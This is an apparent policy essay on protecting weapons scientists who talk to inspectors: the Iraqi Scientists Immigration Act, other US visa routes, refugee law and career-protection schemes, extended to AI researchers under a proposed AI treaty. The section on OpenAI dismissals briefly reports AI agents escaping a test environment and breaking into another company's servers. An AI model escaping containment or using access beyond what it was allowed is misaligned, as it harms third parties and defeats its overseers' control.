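### The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act

The experts' letter supported a bill that senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter had introduced on 8 October 2002. The Senate passed a version that year, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. Senators tried again with S. 205, the U.S. Senate's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), which would have created a new temporary visa called the W visa.

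An applicant had to meet six conditions:

- They had worked at some time in an Iraqi programme to produce weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them.
- They had "critical and reliable information" about such a programme.
- They had given this information to the US government or were willing to.
- They had given it to UN or IAEA inspectors or "may be willing" to.
- Providing the information had put them in danger or would do so.
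- Their admission would serve the public interest or national security.

The third condition is stricter than the fourth. A scientist who would talk to the IAEA but not to the United States could not have qualified, while one who told Washington everything needed only to be possibly willing to meet inspectors. The W visa therefore rewarded defectors more than it protected interviewees. In *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*, Agres reports that Biden described the people it was meant for as having "the courage to betray" Saddam's programmes. A scientist who accepted the visa would have found it hard to deny a spying charge at home.

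The fifth condition covers only danger that results from providing information. A bomb designer whom a foreign intelligence service wanted to kill for his knowledge would not have met it on that basis alone.

The attorney general was to decide each case, in coordination with the secretary of state and the director of central intelligence. His discretion was "unreviewable", so an applicant could not have challenged a refusal in court. He could also waive the usual grounds for refusing entry.

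The bill allowed up to 500 scientists in total, not per year, and relatives did not count towards the limit. The relatives it named were spouses, parents, and sons and daughters, married or not. A brother or sister could come only as an "other relative", if the attorney general agreed. For every relative, he also had to find that admission served the public interest or national security.

Once in the United States, W visa holders had to report their whereabouts and activities, avoid conviction for any crime punishable by a year or more in prison, and answer all government requests for information fully and truthfully. They also had to give up in advance most of their right to contest deportation before they became permanent residents, though they could still object that they would face persecution or torture.

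If the attorney general thought a scientist had met these conditions, he could grant permanent residence to the scientist and the family, again at his unreviewable discretion. The bill set no deadline for his decision. It barred permanent residence for anyone covered by a provision of immigration law on Nazi persecution and genocide. Chemists whose products Iraq had used against the Kurds might therefore have received a W visa through a waiver but been unable to stay permanently.

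The Senate passed S. 205 without objection on 20 March 2003, one day after the war began and two days after the inspectors had left. The last step recorded on LegiList, a bill-tracking website, is the bill's referral to the House subcommittee on immigration on 5 May. It never became law. The fall of Saddam may have made it seem unnecessary, but two scientists were shot later that year after helping the ISG.

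### Other American visas

The administration could have resettled some scientists without S. 205. Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949 lets the director of the CIA, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service together admit people whose presence serves national security or intelligence. Those admitted receive permanent residence at once, regardless of the usual immigration rules. The law allows at most 100 such admissions a year, including immediate family members.

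After the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to other states. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 therefore let up to 750 of them immigrate without a job offer. They needed expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology, but they did not have to reveal anything. The programme expired after four years, and Congress revived it in 2002 and raised the total to 950.

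Congress created the S visa in 1994 for informants. One version is for people with information about criminal organisations, and another is for people endangered by informing on terrorist organisations. Holders can become permanent residents only if their information contributed substantially, for example to a successful investigation. An Iraqi scientist who truthfully reported that a programme had ended might have found it hard to meet that condition.

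| Route | What the scientist must offer | Limit | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA Act, section 7 | Value to national security or intelligence | 100 people a year | Immediate family, within the limit |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act | Expertise | 750 scientists in total, later 950 | Spouse and children, outside the limit |
| S visa, crime | Information about a criminal organisation | 200 informants a year | Spouse, children and parents, outside the limit |
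| S visa, terrorism | Information about a terrorist organisation | 50 informants a year | Spouse, children and parents, outside the limit |
| S. 205 (never law) | Information about Iraq's weapons | 500 scientists in total | The same, and others if the attorney general agreed |

These limits are the most people each law could admit, and actual admissions may have been lower. Families would use up the places quickly. If the two dozen scientists whom Washington wanted in Cyprus had each brought a spouse and two children, they would have needed 96 of the CIA's 100 places a year. At 42 people per family, they would have needed 1,008, or about ten years' worth.

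### Would relocation make a scientist talk?

The argument that scientists will talk if they are offered relocation depends on four premises. The scientist must be able to leave. Everyone the home state might punish in the scientist's place must also be able to leave. Their departure must not reveal that the scientist talked, unless being found out would no longer matter. The host country must keep its promise.

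Iraq had to let its scientists leave because the Security Council had ordered it to. Other governments usually have no such duty. Human rights law recognises a right to leave one's country but allows restrictions to protect national security, which are likely to apply to weapons scientists. A Russian law of 1996, for example, lets the authorities bar people who have known important state secrets from going abroad for five years, and in some cases ten. Unless a treaty expressly gives interviewees a right to travel, the home state can lawfully stop many of them from leaving.

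Getting the family out is harder. Suppose a scientist has a spouse, two children, two parents in their eighties and two married siblings with three children each. That makes 16 people, or 28 if the spouse's family is the same size. The siblings' spouses have parents too, so there is no natural cutoff for whom to include.

S. 205 would have covered the parents, but a father who needs constant medical care may be unable to travel. The siblings would have been admitted only at the attorney general's discretion. Even with visas for everyone, a sister might refuse to go because her husband will not leave his business or his mother. She has no secrets to offer inspectors and would be giving up her home because of the scientist's decision. The scientist also has to ask her beforehand, and every relative who hears the plan might give it away.

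Under the rule from the first section, a scientist speaks if the benefit B exceeds p × H + C. An example shows how much one relative who stays behind can matter. As before, B is 10, the career damage C is 5 and the total harm the government can threaten is 100. Suppose 60 of this would fall on the scientist, spouse and children, 25 on the scientist's parents and 7.5 on each sibling's family. Suppose also that the spouse's relatives are in no danger and that nobody who leaves can be harmed.

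| Who leaves (all numbers invented) | Harm still possible | If leaving gives the scientist away (p = 1) | If it does not (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, spouse and children | 40 | 45, silent | 13, silent |
| The parents as well | 15 | 20, silent | 8, speaks |
| One sibling's family as well | 7.5 | 12.5, silent | 6.5, speaks |
| Everyone | 0 | 5, speaks | 5, speaks |

One sibling left at home is enough to keep this scientist silent if the government treats leaving the country as proof of betrayal. Otherwise, the scientist can talk once the parents are safe, even if the sibling stays. Disguising the reason for leaving may therefore be more useful than finding visas for the last few relatives.

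Dawn reported that some US officials suggested summoning scientists in large batches so that Iraq could not tell whom the inspectors wanted to hear. The same idea could apply to emigration, because leaving under a programme like that of 1992 shows only that someone is an expert who wanted to go. S. 205, by contrast, admitted only people who had given the US government critical information or were willing to, so a W visa would have identified its holder as one of them.

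A family that has left must also rely on the host, and the American terms gave it little security. The administration promised resettlement to those who provided information, and only "some" relatives were to receive asylum. Under S. 205, the same officials who wanted the information would have judged whether the scientist had been truthful enough to stay. If the scientist in the example thinks there is a 10% chance that the host will send everyone back to face the full harm of 100, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15, and the scientist stays silent even though the whole family can leave. The scientist will talk only if that chance is below 5%. A host could reduce it by granting permanent residence before the interview, whatever the scientist then says, but some people would take the visa and reveal nothing.

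### Are these scientists refugees?

Senator Patrick Leahy, a co-sponsor of S. 205, said that many Iraqi scientists would "surely" qualify for asylum or refugee status anyway (*Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, Congressional Record, 2003). He added that a recent law had accidentally cut off the fees that paid for processing such claims, leaving the system's future uncertain.

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An Iraqi still in Baghdad is therefore not a refugee, however great the danger, and the Convention does not oblige any state to bring them out. But it covers people who come into danger only after leaving, so a scientist could become a refugee by giving an interview in Cyprus.

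The hardest part of the test is proving the reason for the persecution. A government will say that it is punishing the scientist for revealing state secrets, which is a crime in most countries, and ordinary prosecution is not persecution. The scientist can reply that the government regards talking to inspectors as political opposition. Refugee law generally covers people persecuted for a political opinion their government wrongly attributes to them, but the claimant still needs some evidence of that motive. In *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), the US Supreme Court rejected the claim of a Guatemalan whom guerrillas had tried to recruit by force, because he had not shown that they were pursuing him because of his political opinion.

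Iraqi scientists had an unusually strong claim to asylum. The Security Council had ordered their government to allow private interviews, so it could not present punishment for attending one as normal law enforcement. Killing a scientist's relatives would not be normal law enforcement in any country. An engineer who faces a fair trial and two years in prison under a general secrecy law has a much weaker claim, particularly if the treaty gave inspectors no right to ask the question. Governments negotiating a treaty could help such people by stating in it that answering inspectors is lawful.

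The Refugee Convention also excludes people if there are serious reasons to believe they committed war crimes or crimes against humanity, which could include scientists who knowingly produced gas for attacks on civilians. These scientists can still rely on the UN Convention against Torture, which forbids states to send anyone, whatever they have done, to a country where they would be in danger of torture. But that convention gives them no right to permanent residence or to bring their families.

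### Danger after resettlement

Some governments pursue people who have left. Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's security service, fled to Britain and died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. A British public inquiry found that President Vladimir Putin probably approved the operation to kill him. Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, was pardoned and moved to England in a 2010 prisoner exchange. In 2018 attackers put a nerve agent on his front door, and he and his daughter, who was visiting from Russia, barely survived.

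Both men were intelligence officers whose former services had special reasons to hate them, so we can learn little from their cases about the danger to an ordinary chemist. But the cases do show that the table's assumption that nobody who leaves can come to harm is too generous for some states. Most governments have easier methods than assassination. They can dismiss a brother from his job, refuse a mother a passport or wait for the exile to become homesick. Hussein Kamel and Shahram Amiri, the best-known defectors from Iraq and Iran, both went home, so neither government had to send an assassin abroad.

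A host country can make an exile harder to find by providing a new name and a home far from other emigrants. A scientist loses more than most people would by changing names, because their degrees, publications and professional contacts are all under the old name.

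## Keeping a career after cooperating

A scientist who stays at home after cooperating can lose as much professionally as one who moves abroad under a new name. Even if a physicist who told inspectors the truth is completely safe from the government, they may never work in physics again.

### Kinds of career harm

Career harm is a lasting loss of income, standing or suitable work. In the rule from the first section, B > p × H + C, it counts toward H if someone inflicts it as punishment after tracing a disclosure, and toward C if the disclosure itself causes it, even if nobody learns who talked.

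| Career harm | What the scientist loses | Place in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The present job and salary | H if it is a punishment, C if the disclosure closes the programme |
| Loss of clearance | Official permission to work with secrets | H |
| Blacklisting | Jobs elsewhere, because the old employer warns others | H |
| Loss of pension or equity | Deferred pay, including company shares | H if the employer cancels it, C if the disclosure makes the shares worthless |
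| Skills that nobody may lawfully hire | Any job in the scientist's specialism | C |

A ban on a weapon can eliminate a scientist's job whether or not the scientist talks, and some skills then have no civilian use. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* adds that he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, the next year and reportedly got no reply.

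Scientists who have already lost their jobs can't lose them by talking to inspectors, so C is close to zero. But while a secret programme is still running, everyone in it knows that a frank answer could put them and their colleagues out of work. A promise of other work matters most to these people, and they need to hear it before the interview.

### The science centre in Moscow

The largest attempt to give weapons scientists other work began when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Fearing that unpaid experts would sell their skills, the US Congress offered them visas, and Western governments paid for civilian research in Russia.

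The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement in Moscow in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The agreement took effect provisionally on 2 March 1994, pending ratification by the Russian parliament, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre arranged approval, financing and monitoring. By 2001, the United States had funded 590 projects through the ISTC and a similar centre in Ukraine, on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. Participants earned $20 to $22 a day in cash, according to Christoff's (2001) report for the US Congress, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

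The ISTC reports that by December 2017 it had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists. That is about $7,500 each, or roughly a year's work at the 2001 daily rate. Christoff puts the total number of Soviet scientists who had developed weapons of mass destruction at 30,000 to 75,000. The number of recipients is slightly above the top of that range, so many of them had probably never worked on weapons.

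Auditors found this in a sister programme, which the US Department of Energy ran partly through the ISTC. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 scientists. More than half of the scientists had never claimed weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department said it had helped create 2,790 lasting private jobs, but it had not checked the number. At one Russian institute it counted 350 jobs, but officials there knew of 160, most of them part-time.

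Giving grants to young colleagues and people who had never worked on weapons was wasteful for a programme meant to keep weapons experts at home. It would be partly an advantage in a programme meant to protect witnesses, because receiving a grant would then reveal little about any one person. The paperwork was a greater danger, because participants had to state whether they had experience with weapons of mass destruction before they could receive money. The programme's files therefore amounted to a list of people whom a foreign intelligence service might want to find.

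The ISTC needed Russia's consent, which it eventually lost. In 2007 a senior Russian nuclear official told the auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and scientists no longer posed a risk. By 2011 Russia had been signalling for more than a year that it would leave the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, and its members renewed the agreement in 2015 with a broader mission.

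Critics also objected that the Moscow centre's money for civilian projects helped keep weapons institutes open. The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, replied that it had built a civilian research community almost from nothing, in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories, Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported. Both could be true, since a grant that lets scientists stay at their own institute also helps fund the institute. A treaty fund that supported scientists inside a suspected weapons institute would face the same objection.

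### Did grants change what scientists intended to do?

Several researchers have tried to measure the effect of such money. In an early survey, the Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov questioned experts in five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. The results suggested that a significant percentage of them might sell their services abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001). Deborah Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber then compared scientists who had received Western grants with those who had not. To Ball's knowledge, nobody had done this systematically before.

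In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Of all respondents, 21% were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12% among grant recipients and 25% among everyone else. These two group figures average to about 18.5%, not 21%, so the overall figure and the breakdown probably do not come from exactly the same set of answers. Ball and Gerber concluded that the aid programmes were a success overall, but warned that a fifth of participants would still consider such work.

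With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the grants may not have caused it. Scientists who apply for Western money and win it may already be more successful at home, or more attached to the West, than those who never apply. Comparing grant winners with unsuccessful applicants would be fairer, but the sample included only about 70 unsuccessful applicants, and the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied.

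Saying one would consider moving is also much easier than moving, and a scientist who depends on Western grants has a reason to give a reassuring answer. The US State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, to evaluate that programme, and later cited the result to justify its spending. The survey also missed many of the most important scientists, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused Ball and Gerber access to its institutes.

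The economist Ina Ganguli found a better way to separate the effect of money from differences between the scientists who get it and those who don't. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to scientists in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Someone with three papers differs little from someone with two, so in *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists just above the cutoff with those just below it. The grant more than doubled publications and kept scientists from leaving research, particularly outside Moscow. Ganguli (2017) also found lasting effects.

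The individual grant seems to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. A second grant, for the research teams of the best-published scientists, seems to have made it easier for team leaders to leave, probably because it kept their research going long enough for foreign institutes to want them. Ganguli measured what people did, which is much better evidence than stated intentions, but the study covers basic researchers and does not examine sales of weapons knowledge.

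None of these studies asked scientists whether they would tell inspectors something their government wanted to hide. The grants were meant to stop scientists from selling their skills. Russia had agreed to the ISTC, so taking ISTC money wasn't disloyal, but answering an inspector's question may be. The evidence makes it plausible that modest, reliable pay lowers C, but gives no reason to think that pay can overcome a fear of prison.

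### The programme for Iraqi scientists

The US State Department tried a smaller version in Iraq, where conditions were much worse. On 18 December 2003 it announced a two-year programme to employ former weapons scientists on civilian work, run by a new Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry in Baghdad. Only $2 million was certain, and the United States said it might add $20 million later, according to CBS News' *U.S. Hires Ex-Saddam Scientists*. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* overstated the funding as "at least $22 million".

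The extra $20 million never came, and neither did $37.5 million that organisers had expected from Iraq's oil revenues. *Securing WMD Expertise*, by Smallwood and Liimatainen, reports that the centre had enrolled about 50 scientists by June 2004 and more than 120 over the next year. It paid them stipends and taught them to use the internet and write proposals. Iraqi ministries hired two dozen members and universities hired a few, but most remained unemployed. Peter Smallwood directed the centre from August 2004 and has an interest in arguing for better funding, but he and Liimatainen are also frank about failure.

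The State Department described the same results more favourably. United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reported that in January 2005 the department's spokesman said the programme had successfully employed some 120 scientists in other fields. He must have been counting people who received a stipend but had no job. According to Fox News, one of them, the director of a former missile factory, was writing a business plan for household goods. The plan needed $8 million of new equipment because looters had emptied the factory.

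American policy had put many of these people out of work. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq after the invasion, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from government jobs. It also broke up the state weapons industry and moved some 50,000 employees to the finance ministry, where they had almost nothing to do and received little pay. A small minority of them were weapons experts, but that included most of the experts in Iraq. Dehgan (2004), who worked on the programme, recalls in *Rebuilding Science in Iraq, One Scientist at a Time* that scientists often joined the party for their careers, since directors of some state companies had to hold a rank that the ban covered. The ban depended on party rank, so a scientist who had told the ISG everything could still be barred from government work.

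The programme also came late. State Department officials could not approach the scientists while the Pentagon was hunting for them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*. When the department offered jobs, many scientists wondered whether the Americans wanted to help them or imprison them. For most of the first year, one staff member ran the programme in Baghdad alongside other duties, and for two months nobody ran it. Members lost confidence, and the centre misplaced papers.

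Dehgan says taking part could be "a death sentence", and a car bomb exploded next to the house of one of the centre's employees. Insurgents threatened and killed some of the experts who worked with the Americans, according to Smallwood and Liimatainen. Hunter and Salama report in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* that a former State Department official said the most common explanation for attacks on the scientists was their interest in working with the coalition. Kidnappers may also have assumed that anyone on an American project had money. Many of the centre's members were too frightened to look for work and lived quietly on their stipends. The stipends ended when a new programme replaced the centre. That programme offered more research grants and fellowships from 2009, after the scientists had waited five years.

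### Three ways to protect a career

Iraq's experience suggests judging a career guarantee both by how much it pays and by what accepting it reveals about a person. Inspectors also have to consider how the guarantee affects the credibility of the testimony, because an accused state will call any reward for a witness a bribe.

| Design | Who pays | Does accepting it mark the person as a source? | Could it look like a bribe? |
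|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed salary for a fixed term | A fund financed by treaty members | Yes, if only sources receive it | Yes, if payment depends on the answers |
| Job at the inspectorate or a neutral institute | The inspectorate's or institute's members | Usually | Yes, especially if the interviewers influence hiring |
| Legal ban on retaliation, with compensation | The employer or home state | Not until the person makes a claim | Hardly, because it only replaces a loss |

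**A guaranteed salary** is best suited to scientists whose programme closes. The treaty should fix the amount and conditions in advance, so that inspectors have nothing to offer or withhold during an interview. The salary also has to last long enough for retraining. A 30-year-old programmer may need only two years, while a 58-year-old weapons designer may need an income until retirement. A salary does not replace a lost pension or lost shares unless the fund covers them separately.

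**A job at an inspectorate or neutral institute** uses a scientist's rare knowledge and preserves more of what scientists value, including interesting work and colleagues. But there will be few such jobs, and a scientist who hopes for one has a reason to please the interviewers, perhaps by exaggerating. Open competitions and a waiting period of several years would reduce this temptation and the suspicion it creates, but the wait would leave the scientist without an income. The ISTC avoided singling people out by paying them for projects at their existing institutes. An inspectorate could do the same only where the institute may lawfully stay open.

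**A ban on retaliation** covers dismissal, blacklisting and cancelled pensions, which the people running a salary fund might not notice. The ban is hard to use because an employer will give another reason for a dismissal, and to prove that the real reason was a disclosure, the scientist must reveal having made one. The law could presume that any dismissal within five years of an interview is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The scientist would then need to prove only that the interview took place, which the home state usually knows anyway.

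Courts may also refuse to examine the harm. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying a worker a security clearance. A state that can revoke a clearance without justifying it to an independent body can end a career in secret research without breaking any rule about dismissal. Compensation would therefore have to be automatic when a scientist loses clearance after an interview, whatever the stated reason. Where the home state controls the courts, a ban on retaliation offers little protection unless money for compensation is already in a foreign account.

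The marking problem can make even a generous salary counterproductive. Take a mild state, with invented numbers: B is 10, H is 20, C is 8 and the chance of discovery is 0.2. The scientist stays silent because the expected loss from speaking is 0.2 × 20 + 8 = 12, which is more than B. If the fund pays only people who talked, C falls to 0, but the payment raises the chance of discovery to 1. The expected loss rises to 20, so speaking is less attractive than it was without the salary. If the fund pays everyone in the programme, C still falls to 0 but the chance of discovery stays at 0.2. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the scientist speaks.

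Paying every scientist in a programme is expensive. Suppose a programme employs 300 scientists, inspectors interview 60 of them and 15 disclose something important. Salaries of $50,000 a year for five years would cost $3.75 million for the 15 and $75 million for all 300. Paying the 60 interviewees, whatever they said, would cost $15 million. The home state would learn nothing from these payments that it had not already learned from the interviews, but scientists would have a financial reason to attend, and colleagues who lost their jobs because of what others said would get nothing.

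The full $75 million is about an eighth of what the ISTC paid in research grants, so governments have spent far more on a related problem. Most of the $75 million would go to people who told inspectors nothing, and taxpayers may object to that, as the auditors objected to grants for scientists without weapons experience. But paying those people helps hide which 15 talked. They also have less reason to resent a colleague they suspect of talking if they keep their income after the disclosure.

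## What AI researchers in rival states would risk

No inspectors have yet questioned an AI lab's staff under a treaty. There is evidence of how governments and employers treat AI researchers now, but we can only infer how they would treat someone who had answered an inspector's questions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the training of new models and ban some AI research. Inspectors would check the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. A minder from the researcher's own government would then hear every answer.

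### How AI researchers differ from weapons scientists

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. The leading companies have thousands of technical staff, and including all software engineers and chip company employees would bring the count to tens of millions. By comparison, US officials thought that about 500 people in Iraq might know something important.

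Even in such a large field, very few people may know any one secret. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had only about 130 employees in early 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder. AI systems may also take over most of the research, as Scher expects. A secret project would then need fewer people, and its government would have fewer suspects if one of them talked.

AI companies often publish the names of their staff, which weapons programmes usually hide. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors, and DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model marks those who have left the team. A foreign intelligence service can therefore find AI researchers without an inspectorate's help, but a leaked list of interviewees would show which of them the inspectors thought most important.

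AI researchers are also far richer than weapons scientists. The Moscow science centre paid former weapons scientists about $20 a day, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025. A rich researcher can more easily afford to lose a job, but much of that wealth may be shares in the company that a disclosure would damage. The salary guarantee from the previous section, $50,000 a year for five years, would replace 2.5% of a $10 million shareholding.

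Iraqi and Iranian weapons scientists mostly worked in their own countries. By contrast, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have parents or siblings in China. Two governments can therefore have power over the same researcher, one through the workplace and the other through citizenship and relatives.

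### Travel limits in China

In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. NDTV, citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not go abroad without approval. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many employees it affected.

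The Chinese government's own role became clearer in May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any foreign trip (*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, ThePrint, 2026). Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, rather than just their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it was unclear how many people the limits covered.

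The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* goes further, reporting that top researchers at many private companies must surrender their passports. It attributes this to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's text mentions passports only at state-owned enterprises. It also dates the DeepSeek case a year too late. The evidence that researchers need approval to travel is therefore much stronger than the evidence that private employers generally hold their passports.

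In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval to travel, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary by 黃 (2026). The measures do not ban all foreign travel, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone on the list. Bloomberg's sources expected the government to add more people over time.

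Officials reportedly want these controls to stop technology and talent from reaching the United States, and none of the reports mentions inspectors. But the controls would also make it very hard to interview researchers abroad, because researchers would have to tell the government about the trip, and the government could keep their family at home.

A separate regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, in the translation Sinocism published as *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets authorities bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests may lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Article 6 lets the authorities withhold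 their reasons if giving them could affect national security.

Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed the regulation, conclude that the authorities cannot bar someone merely because of their occupation or employer, since the technology clause requires a violation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define the prohibited activities vaguely, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Both may be right, because the lawyers describe the regulation's text and Chong describes how officials might apply it. A company column by Timewell (2026) found no reported use of the technology clause as of 6 November.

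The government also has more control than the text of the regulation shows, because the approvals that Bloomberg described apply to people who have broken no rule. A researcher who gave an unapproved interview in Geneva could also be banned from leaving China again after returning, if officials decided that the interview was an unlawful act against China's interests.

### Chinese secrecy law

Prison is a greater danger than losing the right to travel. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who illegally provide state secrets or intelligence to organisations or individuals outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but especially serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and another article allows the death penalty where the harm is especially grave. Article 111 makes no exception for international bodies, but because it covers only illegal disclosures, a researcher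 could have a defence if a treaty and the Chinese law implementing it permit the disclosure.

The government could punish someone for describing a training method even if it had not classified the method as a state secret. Illegally providing trade secrets to foreign organisations has been a separate crime since 2021, with up to five years in prison and more in serious cases. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests. The law also promises rewards to people who report spying, so a colleague who suspected an interviewee would have a reason to tell the police.

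In March 2025 China's Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former engineer, identified only as Liu, to death for selling secrets to foreign intelligence agencies. According to the ministry, Liu sought out buyers and took money, so the case does not show what someone who spoke candidly to an inspector should expect. No international inspector has yet questioned an AI researcher in China, so there is no known case of China punishing one for answering.

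### Prosecution, shares and visas in the United States

Researchers could also face prison under American law. The Economic Espionage Act sets a maximum sentence of ten years for stealing trade secrets and 15 years for doing so to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of both offences for taking confidential files about the company's AI systems. Ding copied the files secretly while working with Chinese companies, which is very different from answering questions in an official interview. But a researcher who described an unpublished training method to a Chinese inspector might still have to convince a prosecutor that the interview wasn't a similar crime.

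Under US export controls, telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States. The maximum sentence for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison. Published research is exempt, and the rules do not control all unpublished AI research, so a researcher's risk depends on what the inspector asks about. If the government classified a project, its staff could also face prosecution under the Espionage Act.

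An American defendant has a much better chance of acquittal than a Chinese one, since Chinese courts convict almost everyone who comes to trial. But a prosecution can do great harm even if it fails. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, and a year later it dropped the case.

Most researchers at American labs probably have more reason to fear their employer than a prosecutor. Their contracts require confidentiality, and a dismissed employee usually loses any shares they have not yet worked long enough to earn. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back such shares, and OpenAI released former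 employees from the promise. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

Foreign researchers may also lose the right to stay. The H-1B, a common US work visa for skilled foreigners, depends on a sponsoring employer. After a dismissal, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Losing a job can therefore force a researcher out of the country even if the employer did not intend it. Permanent residence would remove this danger, but applicants born in mainland China often wait years for it.

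### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 resembles an inspection interview more closely than any of these prosecutions. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

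On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company did not say publicly what the information was.

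The researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says OpenAI's communications about the dismissals "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

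The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not disclose without revealing more sensitive information, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. The account of fear among their former colleagues also comes from the researchers themselves, not from a survey.

Either account would worry someone inspectors wanted to interview. If OpenAI is right, a safety researcher can break confidentiality rules while dealing with outside organisations, perhaps without realising it. If the researchers are right, an employer can invite an outside evaluator and then punish an employee for talking to it. OpenAI had consented to METR's involvement, whereas a treaty inspectorate might ask questions that a company would much rather leave unanswered.

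### What whistleblower rules protect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The law's protections do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report other violations to public authorities.

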